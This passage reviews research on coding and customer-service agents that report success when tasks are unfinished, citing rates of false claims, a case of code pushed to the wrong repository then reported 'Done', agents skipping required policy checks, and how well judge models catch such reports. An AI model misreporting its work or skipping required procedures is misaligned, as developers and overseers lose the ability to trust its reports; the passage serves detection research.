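Agents also report success when a task is unfinished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Some of the claims were minor, such as a wrong count, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed.

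In one case, an agent had to update a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared program. It merged the code, which passed 225 tests, then uploaded the result and reported "Done". Every command had worked, but the agent had uploaded the code to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy. The developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

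Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false claims of success in simulated customer service, where a program checks each run by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 616 of 9,876 runs (about 6%), across eight families of models, the agent claimed success but had failed. Agents made such false claims in 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom.

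In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the service worked, which may have prevented false claims. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap. The share of failed runs with a false claim also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

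An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct final state, so a check of that state would miss the violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that a benchmark counts as successful even though the agent broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. Advani cites a range of 27% to 78% for the share of reported successes that are corrupt.

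In Advani's tests, other language models were poor judges of whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. None of the five judge models scored above 65%, even with the full task specification. They tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 83% on new tasks, but when it flagged a tenth of all runs, half of the flags were false alarms.

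A newer model did better when it was instructed to compare each claim with the evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the record of its work. When a one-sentence prompt asked it to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When detailed instructions told it to identify each claim and check it against the record, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro had similarly reviewed its own Blocksworld plans better with detailed checking instructions than with a general request.

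These scores cover only claims that could be checked against the existing records. If an agent reports that a change has reached a pull request but never looked at the pull request, somebody still has to open it and check.
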